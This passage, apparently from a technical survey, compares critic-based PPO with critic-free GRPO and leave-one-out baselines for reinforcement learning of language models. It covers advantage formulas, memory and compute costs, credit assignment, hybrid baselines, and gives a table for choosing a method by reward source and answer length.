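$$\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}, \qquad \hat A_i^{\text{LOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j .$$

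Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1, and the others earn 0, the leave-one-out advantage is 1 for the correct answer and −1/3 for each wrong one. GRPO's advantages, before it divides by the standard deviation, are 0.75 and −0.25. With $K$ answers, they are always $(K-1)/K$ times the leave-one-out values, so the choice between the two baselines matters little.

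Dropping the critic saves 112 GB of memory in the earlier example with 7 billion parameters, and avoids warm-ups, offsets and inherited biases. *Bringing Value Models Back* estimates that it also cuts computation per iteration to about 0.6 of PPO's for the same number of answers. However, the batch then contains fewer different prompts. Some groups are also wasted, because identical rewards give every answer an advantage of zero. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, the probability that all eight answers in a group are wrong is $0.9^8$, or 43%.

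The group average is a decent estimate of the prompt's value. With rewards of 0 and 1, the leave-one-out baseline has a standard error of at most 0.19 for eight answers and 0.13 for sixteen. But it doesn't reflect how the chance of success changes within an answer. In a made-up example, the policy has a 50% chance of solving a problem until it makes a fatal mistake halfway through, after which the chance is 0. If the baseline is exactly 0.5, the advantages are as follows.

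| Baseline | Tokens before the slip | The slip | Tokens after the slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Accurate critic, λ = 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Accurate critic, λ = 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

At $\lambda = 1$, a critic removes the penalty only from the tokens after the mistake. To remove it from the sound reasoning before the mistake as well, PPO needs a lower $\lambda$, which requires a sufficiently accurate critic. The group average penalises every token in a failed answer, but the earlier tokens also occur in successful answers, where they get +0.5. Over many answers the undeserved penalties cancel out, so the lack of token-level information adds noise without changing the objective.

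Sampling answers in groups slows training when their lengths differ greatly, because training has to wait for the slowest one. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SAO, which samples one answer per prompt and uses it as soon as it is finished. This makes a good critic essential, and SAO relies on value pretraining with a much larger set of data. *Li²SAO* (2026) reports that a light version of SAO without that pretraining did worse than GRPO on single-turn reasoning and better on multi-turn tasks with tools, but lagged well behind early in training.

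The remedy in *Li²SAO* is to start with group comparisons and switch to the critic once it has learnt enough. *Le Critique* includes a gradual version called TETHER, with the baseline

$$b_t = (1-\rho)\,b^{\text{LOO}} + \rho\,V(s_t).$$

The weight $\rho$ starts at 0, and after each batch the program adjusts it to the value that would have best predicted the returns. TETHER did better than the critic alone on all four tasks. Compared with the group average, it did better on two, the same on one and worse on sudoku. It needs memory for a critic and several answers per prompt, so it doesn't save resources, but it is a cautious way to add a critic to a working GRPO setup.

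Critic-free methods also work with learned rewards. In the DVPO experiments, PPO beat GRPO on Arena-Hard for three of the four policies, but on AlpacaEval 2 each method won for two. A team that distrusts its reward model as a starting point for a critic can therefore still use it to score responses in a critic-free method, although dropping the critic does not remove biases in the scores.

### How common each choice is

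There seems to be no published count of how recent training runs obtained their critics, so any ranking of how common each method is relies on researchers' descriptions of the field. Those descriptions consistently present critic-free methods as the usual choice when rewards are verifiable. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes GRPO as widely used for mathematical reasoning, and both *Le Critique* and *Bringing Value Models Back* report a general move away from critics.

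The move away from critics is not complete. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), ByteDance's Seed group used VAPO, which has a critic, to train large models. Critics have also returned in 2026 research on agents. *SPO++* (2026) lists SAO, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* and *SAPO* (2026) as recent methods that learn values from one answer per prompt. In SAPO, the policy and critic share a network. The 2026 projects described here that train a critic for verifiable rewards most often start it from a copy of the language model with a new head. DVPO and reasoning critics seem so far to be research proposals, not established practice.

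The evidence is mixed on whether critics are still initialised from the reward model mainly where rewards come from human preferences. That pattern would make sense, since a reward model already exists in those cases. InstructGPT and InternLM2 fit it, but *Tulu 3*, VC-PPO and VAPO all copied a reward model although a checker supplied the rewards. The more recent shift to copying the policy instead is consistent with the pattern but covers only a handful of projects. A method's popularity is also weak evidence of its quality. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* notes that several technical reports describe their training recipes without extensive experiments showing why they are better than the alternatives.

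### Choosing by reward source, answer length and memory

In the table, short answers have up to a few hundred tokens and long ones have thousands. "Room for a critic" means enough memory to train a second model of about the policy's size. The suggestions are starting points, and few rest on a direct comparison.

| Source of the reward | Answers | Room for a critic? | First choice | Main caution |
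|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Short | Yes | Critic copied from the reward model, with value pretraining | Check the offset, the scale and any suspected bias |
| Reward model | Short | No | GRPO or leave-one-out, or adapters on a frozen backbone | Biases in the scores remain |
| Reward model | Long | Yes | Copy of the reward model or SFT model, with longer value pretraining and λ at or near 1 | Little direct evidence for either start |
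| Reward model | Long | No | GRPO or leave-one-out | Watch for growing answer length |
| Preference data only | Short | Only for a frozen one | DVPO | The policy may exploit the frozen value model |
| Checker | Short | Yes or no | GRPO or leave-one-out | Very easy and very hard prompts give little signal |
| Checker | Long, one turn | No | GRPO or leave-one-out | All tokens share one advantage |
| Checker | Long, one turn | Yes | Copy of the policy with a bounded head, and a group baseline until the critic predicts better | Twenty or thirty warm-up steps may be too few |
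| Checker, with reference solutions | Long | Yes | The same critic, with the solution as extra input | Never show it the answer's own outcome |
| Checker | Many turns, very uneven length | Yes | Heavily pretrained critic with one answer per prompt | Without the pretraining, expect a slow start |
| Checker | Long, and progress has stalled | Yes, with several times GRPO's computation | Critic that reasons in text | The measured gain is small and comes from one run |
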